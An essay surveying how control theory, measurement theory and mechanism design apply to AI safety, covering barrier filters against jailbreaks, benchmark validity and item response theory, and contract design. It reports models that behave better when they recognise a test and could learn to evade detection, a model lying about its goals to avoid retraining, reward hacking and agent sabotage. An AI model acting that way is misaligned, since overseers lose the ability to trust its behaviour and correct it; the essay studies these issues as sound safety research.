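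The results were worse against an attack that adapts to the defence and was not used in training. Its success rate fell from 74% to 19.6% on Ministral-8B, but only from 70% to 53% on Gemma-2-9B, where results varied widely between runs. On the small model Qwen2-1.5B, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 24.9% to 13.0%, although the paper describes usefulness as preserved. Three other steering methods caused a similar drop, so the barrier may not be the cause. The harm from stronger steering was clearer. At the highest setting on Qwen2-1.5B, the ordinary attacks never succeeded, but the over-refusal rate on a test of harmless prompts reached 77%, compared with 28% for the unmodified model.

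Two more theoretical papers treat the layers of a model as moments in time. Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, imagine an extra token at the start of the prompt, which a controller can adjust as the text passes through the layers. The last token determines the next word, so the extra token influences it only indirectly. They prove that, for almost any choice of the model's attention weights, this indirect influence is enough to move a toxicity classifier's score whenever needed, which is close to a controllability result. The proof requires that the classifier be smooth and that, at every point outside the interior of the safe region, there be some direction in which its score changes. The paper does not design or test a controller.

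### The case for control theory

*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) argues that formal control theory should be central to alignment research. Perrier says that many alignment results concern particular models and are hard to generalise because researchers have not stated them in a common mathematical form. Perrier adds that researchers lack a shared account of where each safeguard acts and how it affects the others.

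For the second gap, Perrier proposes an Alignment Control Stack of ten layers, from hardware at the bottom, through training and the model's outputs, to society at the top. Each layer has its own state, measurements and possible corrections. The scheme makes it easier to ask how safeguards interact, for example whether badly managed training data could undermine a filter on the model's outputs, but it does not provide the answers.

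A toy example shows how the mathematics might connect two layers. A vector w contains the model's weights, training changes them by u and adds random noise ξ, and a behaviour score y depends on the weights and on noise v:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + ξ(t),  y(t) = c·w(t) + v(t).

Perrier then applies a standard method that estimates the weights from the scores and chooses the correction with the lowest penalty. But the example has the same defect as the audit that averages two topics. Every score reflects the same combination of weights, c·w, however many scores the developer collects. If noise affects several weights independently, uncertainty about the other combinations grows without limit, so the steady estimator the example relies on does not exist. The developer could still hold the score near its target while the weights drifted in ways it does not reflect. The example is therefore a better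 illustration of why observability matters than of how to control a model.

The 2026 reviews report more results. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues describe proofs that the internal representations of tokens in simplified language models converge as the number of layers grows. To test this, researchers repeatedly fed GPT-2 XL's output back into it. After four passes, a sentence about neural networks had become "The" repeated over and over. This is a success for control methods, but in normal use the model processes its input only once, and the result concerns architecture more than alignment. The review's short section on alignment mainly covers methods that act while a model writes. Nosrati and colleagues also cover the use of language models to design controllers, so their review is only partly about controlling the models themselves.

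Control theory is less neglected than it was before 2024, although much of the new work comes from control engineers. Silvestre and colleagues presented their proof at a control conference, and the review by Rodríguez Abella and colleagues grew out of a lecture at another. Machine-learning researchers have begun to take part. *RBCBF*, which combines barrier control with returning to an earlier point in an answer, appeared in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Alignment research has taken up barrier functions more visibly than the older results on delay and observability, which may be just as relevant to a company that audits and retrains its models.

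### What the guarantee covers

Critics object that a language model has no agreed state of manageable size. The choices made so far support them.

| Work | State | What the controller changes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miyaoka and Inoue | The text so far | Probabilities of the next token | Sentiment |
| Tran and colleagues | Internal values at one layer | Those values | Learned safety of the answer |
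| Silvestre and colleagues | All tokens as they pass through the layers | The first token | Toxicity |
| Perrier | The model's weights | Updates during training | A general measure of behaviour |

This part of the objection has less force for a fixed model that only writes text, because the text so far is an exact state that determines the probability of every possible next token. The state is very large, but a barrier filter only has to calculate h for the candidates it considers. The difficulty returns when a model uses tools, because the state must then include the files, websites and people that the model affects.

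Engineers can derive a car's h from its position and speed, but h for text must be learned from examples, so the theorem guarantees only that the learned h stays positive. Suppose 10% of possible continuations are harmful, and h accepts 5% of the harmful ones and 90% of the harmless ones. About 0.6% of the accepted continuations will still be harmful, which is a large improvement but not a guarantee of safety. An attacker can also search for continuations that h wrongly accepts, which may explain why the adaptive attack on Gemma-2-9B still succeeded about half the time.

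Errors can also enter h during training. Miyaoka and Inoue point out that they trained their classifier on whole texts, while the filter applies it to fragments. Tran and colleagues had labels only for complete answers, so they marked every token of a harmful answer as unsafe, including any harmless opening words. They acknowledge that their guarantee depends on the learned barrier capturing the intended property.

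Perrier replies that control theory does not require a perfect model. Robust control seeks guarantees that hold for every model error up to a stated size, and stochastic control uses probabilities instead of certainties.

*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows how the robust approach could work by extending the method of Silvestre and colleagues so that the system keeps a set distance from the boundary. The method requires a smooth classifier, so a developer may have to replace the original with a smooth approximation. If the two classifiers' scores never differ by more than 0.04, and the filter keeps the approximation's score 0.10 inside its limit, the original's score stays at least 0.06 inside. The margin can also absorb limited disturbances to the controller's input. Singh and colleagues tested the filter in simulations on a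 small transformer, and they state that the guarantees apply to their idealised model and its score, not to a language model in use.

But the 0.04 in this example is the difference between two classifiers, and it doesn't measure how far the original classifier is from actual harm. A margin can cover that second error only if someone can bound it. Testing on sample texts gives an average error, while the guarantee depends on the largest one.

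Stochastic control is less demanding because it needs only the probability of a failure. But small probabilities add up over a long answer. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of a failure, a 1,000-token answer would have a 63% chance of at least one. Keeping that chance below 1% would require a failure rate of about one in 100,000 tokens. The estimate also has to come from texts like those the model will process in use, which is difficult when attackers choose the prompts.

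Both replies are mathematically sound, but both require a measured error. An engineer who is unsure of an aircraft's mass can weigh it, whereas a researcher who wants to find the error in a toxicity score needs another way to establish how toxic a text is, and human raters may disagree about that too.

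## Measurement theory: what a safety score measures

A filter that keeps a toxicity score within a limit is useful only if the score tracks toxicity. Measurement theory is the study of how numbers can represent attributes and which conclusions those numbers support. Psychologists developed much of it, under the name psychometrics, to measure attributes such as intelligence that nobody can observe directly. Safety researchers have the same difficulty when they try to measure a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

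### Scales and permitted changes

Suppose judges rate the harm in each answer from 1 (none) to 5 (severe). They may agree that a 4 is worse than a 3 without knowing whether the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 1 to 2. This scale is ordinal, and any recoding that keeps the order preserves its information. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps mean equal differences, so a recoding can only multiply every number by the same positive constant and add a constant. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so a recoding can only multiply.

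A conclusion is safe to draw if it stays true under every change that the scale permits. A comparison of mean ratings between two models with two rated answers each fails this test.

| Codes for the five levels | Model A's ratings | Model B's ratings | A's mean | B's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 and 5 | 2 and 3 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 1, 4, 5, 5.5, 6 | 1 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

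The same answers make model A look more harmful with the first set of codes and model B with the second. With either set, A gave the worst of the four answers, and half of A's answers but none of B's reached the fourth level. The order of the means stays the same under every recoding that keeps the levels in order only if one model has at least as large a share of its answers at or above every level as the other. That condition fails here because B has more answers at or above the second level, while A has more at or above the fourth.

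Evaluators still average such ratings. HELM Safety, a leaderboard run at Stanford University, has two language models rate each answer on a five-point rubric and averages the results. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) audited part of that leaderboard and counted an answer as a pass only if both models gave it the top rating. This rule uses only the order of the ratings, but it treats an answer rated just below the top the same as one rated at the bottom.

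Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026), in *AuAu*, a benchmark for authoritarian tendencies, made a similar choice. Their human annotators found it partly ambiguous where an answer belonged on an agreement scale, so the study recorded only whether the answer agreed or disagreed. They also corrected for mistakes by the language models that judged the answers. If a judge flags a share q of all answers, catches a share t of the truly authoritarian ones and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

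true share = (q − f) / (t − f).

If a judge flags 10% of answers, with a true positive rate (t) of 85% and a false positive rate (f) of 5%, the estimated true share is 6.25%. But t and f are calculated from answers that people have labelled, so the correction brings the judge into line with those people on average. It doesn't show whether their labels capture the right attribute.

### Construct validity

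In psychology, a construct is the attribute that a test is meant to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct it is taken to measure. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) introduced the idea after an American Psychological Association committee had spent four years working out what psychologists should investigate before they publish a test.

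For many constructs, no better measurement exists to check a test against. Cronbach and Meehl proposed using a nomological network instead, which is a set of theoretical claims that connect the construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. "Nomological" comes from the Greek for "lawful" (Trochim, *The Nomological Network*). A theory of refusal might predict that models with high scores also refuse harmful requests in new wordings, that safety training raises the score, and that prompt length makes little difference. Each successful prediction supports the test. A failed one means that either the test or the theory is wrong, and further work has to establish which.

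Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed a simpler account in *The Concept of Validity*. A test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Suppose that larger models both refuse more harmful requests and read more carefully. A refusal test that actually measures careful reading would then correlate with refusal and might pass several checks in a network, but on the causal account it would not be a valid test of refusal.

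The causal account also suggests an experiment in which developers could train a model to refuse more, keep its reading ability the same, and see whether the score changes. Psychologists can seldom run this kind of experiment on a person. The dispute over definitions continues in the AI literature. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts and favors the older, nomological one.

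For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 reviewers read 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these articles, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested, as was often the case for alignment targets such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity, even though the reviewers accepted fairly light evidence, including an argument that the design better captured what users want. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

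The reviewers' judgements were imperfect measurements too. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their mean agreement beyond chance was 0.524, where 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean agreeing about 76% of the time. The broad findings can still hold despite this much disagreement, but a difference of a few points between two of the percentages would mean little.

### Item response theory

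A raw score treats every question alike. Item response theory (IRT) estimates a test-taker's ability together with the properties of each question. In the two-parameter version, a model with ability θ passes a question with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b)).

The difficulty b is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing, and the discrimination a sets how steeply that chance rises near that point. The curve has the same shape as the one that reward models use for comparisons. On a safety benchmark, "ability" means a tendency to give whatever answer the benchmark rewards, usually a refusal.

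Take two questions. Question 1 has a = 1 and b = 0, and question 2 has a = 3 and b = 1. A model with ability 1 passes them with probabilities of 73% and 50%, and a model with ability 2 with probabilities of 88% and 95%. Question 2 therefore separates these two models much better. Statisticians express this as information,

I = a² P (1 − P),

which comes to 0.20 for question 1 and 2.25 for question 2 at an ability of 1. The standard error of an ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Ten questions like question 2 would give a standard error of about 0.21 there, and it would take some 114 questions like question 1 to do as well. For a model with ability −1, the order reverses. Such a model almost always fails question 2, and question 1 carries about nine times as much information.

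An adaptive test exploits this by choosing each question according to the answers so far. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tried this on eight safety benchmarks with answers from up to 192 language models. The paper estimated the questions' properties from three quarters of the models and tested the method on the rest. With about ten questions, the adaptive test estimated a model's full score on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18–34% less error than ten random questions, and reproduced the ranking of models with a correlation of 0.92 to 0.94. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench consist of harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless ones that look harmful.

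The saving relative to the full benchmarks was 97–99%, but most of it comes from using fewer questions rather than from selecting them carefully. With 25 questions, the advantage of careful selection over random choice had shrunk to 4–21%, and with 50, random choice did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. An evaluator who can run 50 questions per benchmark may not need IRT to shorten the test.

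*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports savings of at least 80% on every benchmark where a shorter test could reproduce the ranking well. It also applies IRT to benchmarks that have become too easy. On one, 67 of 77 models had safety scores above 0.95, and their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Since that benchmark has 1,000 questions, a score of 0.957 means 43 unsafe answers and a score of 0.999 means one, so the difference is real. But the abilities ranked models almost exactly as the raw scores did, with correlations of at least 0.97, so IRT mainly stretched the top of the scale.

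The distance between two models on the stretched ability scale depends on the choice of a logistic curve. If one stretched the scale further and bent the curve to match, the new curve would fit the same answers equally well, with the models in the same order but at different distances. An evaluator can safely conclude that one model ranks above another, but should be more cautious about concluding that its lead is twice that of a third model.

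### One attribute or several

A short test reproduces the faults of the long one, so what the benchmarks measure matters more. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability on each benchmark and used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. For the 134 models with complete data, one factor explained 47% of the variance in these abilities, two explained 69% and three 77%.

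The factors are called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench belong to refusal strictness, and the abilities they measure have a correlation of 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard belongs to the same factor, but its correlations with the other two are around −0.7, because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Averaging the eight scores therefore counts refusal several times and hides the extra refusals of harmless requests. A developer could raise the average by making a model refuse more of everything.

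The number of factors is less certain than the headline suggests. One version of a standard test retained three factors and another retained two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they cannot cleanly decide between them. They also describe the factor names as summaries, not validated constructs. There is some reason for this caution, because AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer both test whether models refuse harmful requests, yet neither was grouped under the refusal factor.

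Stewart and colleagues examined whether even a single benchmark measures just one thing. HELM Safety has four datasets that might measure what they call harmful refusal. On three of them, the 81 models passed 92–94% of the questions, which left too little variation to analyse. They therefore used the fourth, HarmBench, which had a pass rate of 67%. Its 398 usable questions consist of 199 direct harmful requests, 99 that set the request in a longer context and 100 that ask for copyrighted text.

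If the answers depend on one attribute, a formula with one ability per model should predict answers that were not used to fit it about as well as a formula with several. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the answers, fitted each formula to the rest and repeated this five times. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the formula gave to what actually happened. A lower log-loss is better. The last column converts each result into a typical value of p.

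| Formula | Abilities per model | Log-loss | Typical p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter | 1 | 0.470 | 63% |
| Equal discrimination for all questions | 1 | 0.330 | 72% |
| Two-parameter plus a guessing term | 1 | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two-parameter, one ability per type of request | 3 | 0.258 | 77% |
| Two-parameter, one ability per subject | 7 | 0.255 | 77% |

A formula with one ability predicts much worse than one with three, but the figure of 0.470 exaggerates the gap. Something probably went wrong in fitting the two-parameter formula with a single ability, because the equal-discrimination formula is a special case of it and still predicted far better. The fairer comparison is between 0.322 for the equal-discrimination formula and 0.258 for the three-ability formula, which predicted better in all five repetitions.

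Much of the remaining gap comes from copyright. Whether a model reproduces a song lyric depends largely on whether it memorised the lyric, which has little to do with recognising a dangerous request. Without the copyright questions, fitting one ability gave a log-loss of 0.293, and fitting separate abilities for direct and contextual requests gave 0.278. The difference appeared in every repetition but is small, and the two abilities correlated at 0.785 in the full analysis. For many purposes one could treat them as a single tendency to refuse. The audit is strong evidence against including copyright in the same score, and weaker evidence that refusal involves two separate abilities.

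Stewart and colleagues also tested for differential item functioning, which occurs when two groups of equal overall ability have different chances of passing a particular question. For example, a test might be half direct requests and half copyright requests. One developer's models refuse 90% of the direct requests and 50% of the copyright ones, while another's refuse 70% of both. Their overall scores are equal, but the first developer's models are more likely to pass any question that is a direct request. The problem would be with the total score, which combines performance on two different kinds of request.

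Something like this seems to have happened with HarmBench. When the audit matched 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models on the overall score, 13 questions showed a difference between the developers. When it matched them separately on each type of request, only one did. Stewart and colleagues don't conclude that the developers' models are alike, because the separate abilities are estimated from the same questions, so matching on them could hide a real difference. Groups can also have different average scores without any question behaving differently for matched models. Closed models averaged 0.776 and open models 0.507, but no question showed a difference after matching.

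### Tests that share a name

Psychologists have two further checks that need no theory of the answers. Tests of the same construct should agree (convergent validity), and tests of different constructs should agree less (discriminant validity). In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by what they are supposed to measure, and compared how the benchmarks rank the models. They dropped eight benchmarks that hardly separated the models or were too sensitive to answer format.

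Benchmarks of reasoning mostly agreed with one another, but they agreed about as well with benchmarks of knowledge. Safety benchmarks agreed less. Those for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content often correlated only weakly with others of the same name, and some correlations were close to zero or negative. Desai and colleagues do not take this as proof that the benchmarks were badly built, because a concept like bias may cover several things that need not be correlated. But a developer who reports "a bias benchmark" without naming it tells the reader little.

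BBQ, a widely reported bias test, is the most awkward case. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, with an average difference of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Desai and colleagues found that BBQ is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, so a model could appear to become fairer just because it reasons better.

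How closely two benchmarks agreed also depended more on whether they shared a scoring format than on whether they shared a concept. In a regression predicting agreement, a shared format (multiple choice, exact match or a language-model judge) had a coefficient of 0.275, compared with 0.138 for a shared concept. When the analysis distinguished only between language-model judges and all other formats, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of the concept disappeared.

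The three factors found by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could partly reflect differences in scoring method. Language-model judges scored all four benchmarks in the refusal factor, a search for set phrases scored both in the contextual-harm factor, and other automatic scorers handled the two in the truthfulness factor. Scoring the same answers in several ways would test this explanation. The evidence is stronger for the conflict between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, since Desai and colleagues also found it with a different set of models and benchmarks.

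### Few test-takers, closely related

Psychologists usually fit IRT to thousands of people, and they assume that one person's answers do not depend on another's. AI researchers have a hundred or two hundred models, many from the same families. Of the 192 models in the eight-benchmark study, 36 came from Alibaba's Qwen series.

Small samples make the estimates unstable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and used one half to choose the 25 most discriminating AdvBench questions. In the other half, those questions kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. Adding statistical assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%, but chance still played a part in which questions ranked highest.

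Family resemblance makes the effective number smaller still. If n models come in families of m, and r is the correlation between relatives, their average carries about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1) r)

unrelated models. With 192 models in families of eight and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 43. Nobody knows the right r for safety benchmarks. Desai and colleagues allowed for the problem by resampling whole families when they calculated confidence intervals for their correlations, and others could do the same.

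Models also differ in ways that people do not, such as size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the factors researchers extract from capability benchmarks are often proxies for model size, which dominates the other differences between models. In Kearns's alternative, size influences capabilities, which in turn influence scores. This method removed the dominant factor and predicted results on new benchmarks better than an earlier method that extracts capabilities from benchmark scores but ignores measurement error. Safety evaluators could use the same approach, although Kearns tested it only on capabilities.

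### Questionnaires written for people

Another objection is that psychologists designed their tests for human minds. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models with established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. Each model also did a related everyday task, such as writing reference letters for male and female candidates or recommending neighbourhoods to white and Black users.

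Sexism and racism scores had a correlation of 0.47, in line with studies of people, so the questionnaires passed a convergent check. But the scores did not predict what the models did. For sexism and racism, models with better questionnaire scores tended to behave worse. Trivial changes to the questionnaires also changed the answers. When Jung and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, one model kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire.

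Einwiller and colleagues found a similar gap, but in the opposite direction. The 17 models they tested endorsed authoritarian statements far more often on questionnaires than in realistic writing tasks, so an evaluator can't assume that questionnaires make models look better than they are. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement about women may trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not. They used only one everyday task per attribute, and a different task might have given a different correlation.

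The position paper *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) concludes from such problems that researchers should build new tests or recalibrate the old ones. This is a good argument against borrowing psychologists' questionnaires, but a much weaker one against borrowing the methods they use to check questionnaires, since those methods exposed the problems. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion* to its textbook on AI measurement reports that IRT models fit AI benchmark data well because the data consist of pass-or-fail answers to questions of varying difficulty. A good fit doesn't establish validity, though, because the data can fit the model perfectly even when the test measures the wrong thing, as Jung and colleagues' result for sexism and racism suggests.

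A more basic problem is deciding what counts as a test-taker. Jung and colleagues treated each model as one individual. Other researchers give a model many personas and treat it as a population, but the results may depend on the personas. Factor analysis relies on meaningful differences between individuals, and no one has settled which differences between models should count.

### Models that recognise a test

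A model that detects a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Person-fit statistics from item response theory (IRT) provide a partial check by measuring how improbable a model's pattern of answers is for a test-taker of its estimated ability.

Suppose an easy question has b = −2, a hard one has b = 2, and both have a = 2. A model with ability 0 passes the easy one 98% of the time and the hard one 2% of the time. It will pass only the easy question about 96% of the time, and only the hard one about 0.03% of the time. Both patterns give a raw score of one out of two, but passing only the hard question should make an examiner suspicious.

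Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on HarmBench by telling models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. Some models received this instruction for every question, others only for the category where they were weakest or when a trigger phrase appeared. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models, the statistic flagged 80–100% of the models that changed their behaviour selectively, but only about 35% of those that became cautious throughout. Uniform caution produces a pattern that is ordinary for a model of higher ability, so the statistic has little to detect.

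An evaluator with an earlier ability estimate can look for a sudden shift instead. This check caught 84% of the uniformly cautious runs, and together the two checks caught 94–97% of all the altered runs. The comparison works only if the model behaved normally during the earlier testing. If it has recognised every test since its release, the earlier estimate is inflated too.

False alarms also limit the method. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 models behave selectively, and person-fit flags 45 of them along with 95 ordinary models. Only about a third of the flagged models would then be behaving selectively. That is acceptable for deciding which models to examine further, but not for accusing a developer. The experiment also used models instructed to act cautiously. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that they did not test models trained to avoid detection, which could learn to produce an ordinary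 pattern.

### Uptake in 2025 and 2026

Measurement theory is less neglected than it was a few years ago. Of the five large studies of benchmarks described here, one dates from 2025 and four from 2026. Alignment researchers took part in this work. Spagliardi and colleagues worked within the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, which trains newcomers to the field and also supported the eight-benchmark study. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, supplied two of that study's four authors and contributed to the review by Bean and colleagues.

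The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also taken up the subject. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post on NIST's blog, Keller, Steed and Bergman list construct validity first among open questions and write that many evaluations do not state precisely what they measured. In February 2026, NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* announced a technical report that distinguishes two meanings of an accuracy figure: performance on the benchmark's own questions and performance on the wider range of questions they represent.

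If a model always gives the same answer to the same question and gets 80 out of 100 right, its accuracy on those questions is exactly 80%, but the 95% confidence interval for similar questions in general runs from about 72% to 88%. NIST recommends a family of statistical models closely related to IRT, which estimate each system's capability along with each question's difficulty, and demonstrates them on 22 language models. It describes the technique as established in other fields but not common among AI evaluators. The three benchmarks in the demonstration test knowledge and reasoning, not safety.

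So far, these methods have been taken up mostly in research papers and official guidance. None of these works documents a developer changing a release decision because of a validity study. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend that leading laboratories adopt the methods, which suggests that adoption there is still limited.

Psychologists were slow as well. Borsboom (2006) complained that psychometric models had hardly reached mainstream psychological testing after a century of development. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice on construct validity, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

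## Mechanism design: rules for agents that pursue their own goals

A model that recognises a test can give whatever answers earn a good score. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules that bring about the intended result even when the people or machines subject to them pursue their own goals in this way.

### Hidden actions and private information

Economists call the party who delegates work the principal and the party who does it the agent. A shop owner can see what a salesperson sells but not how hard the salesperson tries, and the two may want different things. Participants may also have private information, such as the highest price a customer would pay. Similarly, a developer lacks information that a coding model has if the model has detected a flaw in its program and does not report it.

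Rules are incentive compatible if each participant does best by acting honestly or as intended. One example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth $100 to a bidder. Bidding $120 instead of $100 changes the result only if the best rival bid is between $100 and $120, and then the bidder overpays. Bidding $80 changes it only if the best rival bid is between $80 and $100, and then the bidder misses a bargain.

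Many familiar rules lack this property. The Nobel Prize's public explainer, *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), gives the example of a piano sale. Erika owns the piano, Peter may buy it, and neither knows what it is worth to the other. Each writes down a price, and if Peter's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Erika can gain by asking for more than the piano is worth to her, and Peter can gain by offering less than it is worth to him.

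Suppose each value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. In an equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. In the best equilibrium, Erika asks for two thirds of her value plus $250, and Peter offers two thirds of his plus $83. They then trade only if the piano is worth at least $250 more to Peter than to Erika. With values of $300 and $700 they trade at $500, but with values of $400 and $600 they miss a trade that would have benefited both.

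The revelation principle states that if people reach a result through such manoeuvres, a designer can reach the same result by asking for their private information under rules that make honesty an equilibrium. A mediator could ask Erika and Peter for their true values, calculate the prices they would have written down and apply the old rule to those prices. Lying to the mediator would have the same effect as writing down a different price, which neither wanted to do.

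Those trades are still missed with the mediator. The principle is useful because it lets the designer consider only rules that make honesty worthwhile. For the piano, checking those rules is enough to show that no rules produce larger gains on average, as long as both parties are free to refuse.

Participants also have to believe that the mediator will use their reports only as promised. If a developer asks a model about its goals and retrains it whenever it admits to bad ones, a model that wants to keep its goals has a reason to lie.

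### A contract for an agent with unknown options

*Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) studies a principal who knows some but not all of the agent's possible actions. The principal sees only the output, cannot set pay below zero and wants the contract with the highest worst-case payoff.

Suppose the principal pays a share a of output and knows one action that produces y on average and costs the agent c. That action would leave the agent with ay − c. The agent will choose an unknown action only if it is at least as good, so the agent's average pay will be at least ay − c in any case. For every dollar the agent receives, the principal keeps (1 − a)/a dollars. The principal's average income is therefore at least

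(1 − a)/a × (ay − c) = (1 − a)(y − c/a).

With y = 100 and c = 25, the guarantee depends on the share as follows.

| Agent's share | Principal's guarantee | Principal's income if the agent takes the known action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 11.7 | 70 |
| 0.4 | 22.5 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 25.0 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 23.3 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 13.8 | 20 |

The best share is √(c/y), which is 0.5 here. In the worst case, the agent takes a free action that produces just over 50. The agent then earns just over 25, slightly more than it would earn from the known action after subtracting its cost, and the principal keeps just over 25.

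Carroll proved that no other single contract gives a better guarantee. For example, a fixed bonus of 50 for any output of at least 60 pays the agent the same as the half share does for the known action. But if the agent also has a free action that produces 60 slightly more than half the time and nothing otherwise, the agent will prefer it, and the principal will keep only about 5 on average.

Offering the agent a menu of contracts does not improve the guarantee either, but choosing a contract at random can. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* shows that the gain from randomizing has no upper limit. Each contract in the best random mix still pays the agent a share of output.

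### When one action could be ruinous

Carroll's argument requires that output never fall below zero. Suppose the agent can also take a free gamble that produces +400 or −1,000 at even odds. If the agent receives half the output and its pay cannot fall below zero, it earns 200 or nothing, an average of 100, compared with 25 from the known action. The principal gains 200 or loses 1,000, an average loss of 400. The proof fails because the principal's income is no longer a fixed multiple of the agent's pay.

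Carroll notes that if the worst possible output is not zero, the best contract pays a share of the output above that worst level. With a worst output of −1,000, the best share is about 15% of everything above −1,000. The agent then prefers the known action to the gamble, but receives about 166 for producing 100. If the worst output is −D, the best guarantee in this example is

125 − 10√(100 + D).

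This gives 25 when D is 0, as before, but −207 when D is 1,000. The guarantee becomes negative once D exceeds about 56, and above that a principal who cares only about the worst case is better off not hiring the agent.

A developer who gives an AI agent access to a company's systems can't list everything the agent might do, and some of the unlisted actions could be far worse than doing nothing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in a research agenda, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, that Carroll's result assumes no action, such as corporate sabotage, could severely harm the principal. AISI asks which mechanism is best when a principal must weigh reducing the chance of harm against keeping the model useful.

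Without the floor on pay, the principal could solve the problem by selling the business to the agent for 75. The agent would then keep all the output and bear all the losses, so it would refuse the gamble, which loses 300 on average. But this works only if the agent can pay for the losses, and an AI agent may have nothing to pay with.

### Rewards as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a model's reward function with an employment contract. A complete contract would state the agent's reward for every action in every situation. Real contracts have gaps because the parties cannot foresee everything, drafting is expensive, and courts cannot verify some facts. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. For example, when OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system circled the targets that gave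 points and never finished the race.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that mistakes in rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should look for the best incomplete reward. Economists' work on jobs with several tasks gives some guidance. A school that pays teachers by test scores encourages them to neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, and a fixed salary may work better. Likewise, if courtesy to other drivers is hard to reward, a self-driving car may drive better when its developer rewards speed less strongly.

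They also reinterpreted the sale of a business to the agent as giving a model a reward based on everything the owner values. They suggested that a photo-tagging system might be rewarded for correct tags, the size of the social network, its advertising revenue and the absence of bad publicity. This broader reward could discourage offensive mistakes that the designer had not listed. But it would still be incomplete, because the system would also gain from anything else that raised revenue.

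Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield base their main argument on a robot that carries boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path and the reward covers only boxes, the robot knocks the vase over. A human mover whose contract also leaves out vases walks around it, because courts, employers and social norms add unwritten terms. The two conjectured that any robust solution to alignment will need a way for AI systems to consult such outside norms. In their view, a fixed list of norms would not be enough, because the right choice changes if the boxes contain urgent medical supplies or the vase is sacred.

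The contract comparison has since led to broader proposals. *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) suggests leaving AI systems' goals as they are and changing the rules around them. In its example, two systems each want as much cake as possible, while their user wants an equal division. If one system cuts the cake and the other picks a piece first, the one cutting does best by dividing it in half.

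For harder cases, they proposed using software to search for rules, scoring each set on its social value minus a penalty for what participants could gain by misrepresenting their goals. Somebody still has to write the formula for social value, which is easy for dividing a cake equally and much harder for fairness in hiring. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and note that AI systems may not maximise anything as consistently as the theory assumes. Their paper proposes a research programme and contains no experiments.

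### What a strategic model would reveal

In mechanism design, the designer usually takes the participants' information as given and chooses the rules. Information design studies who should learn what, and what a well-informed party would choose to disclose.

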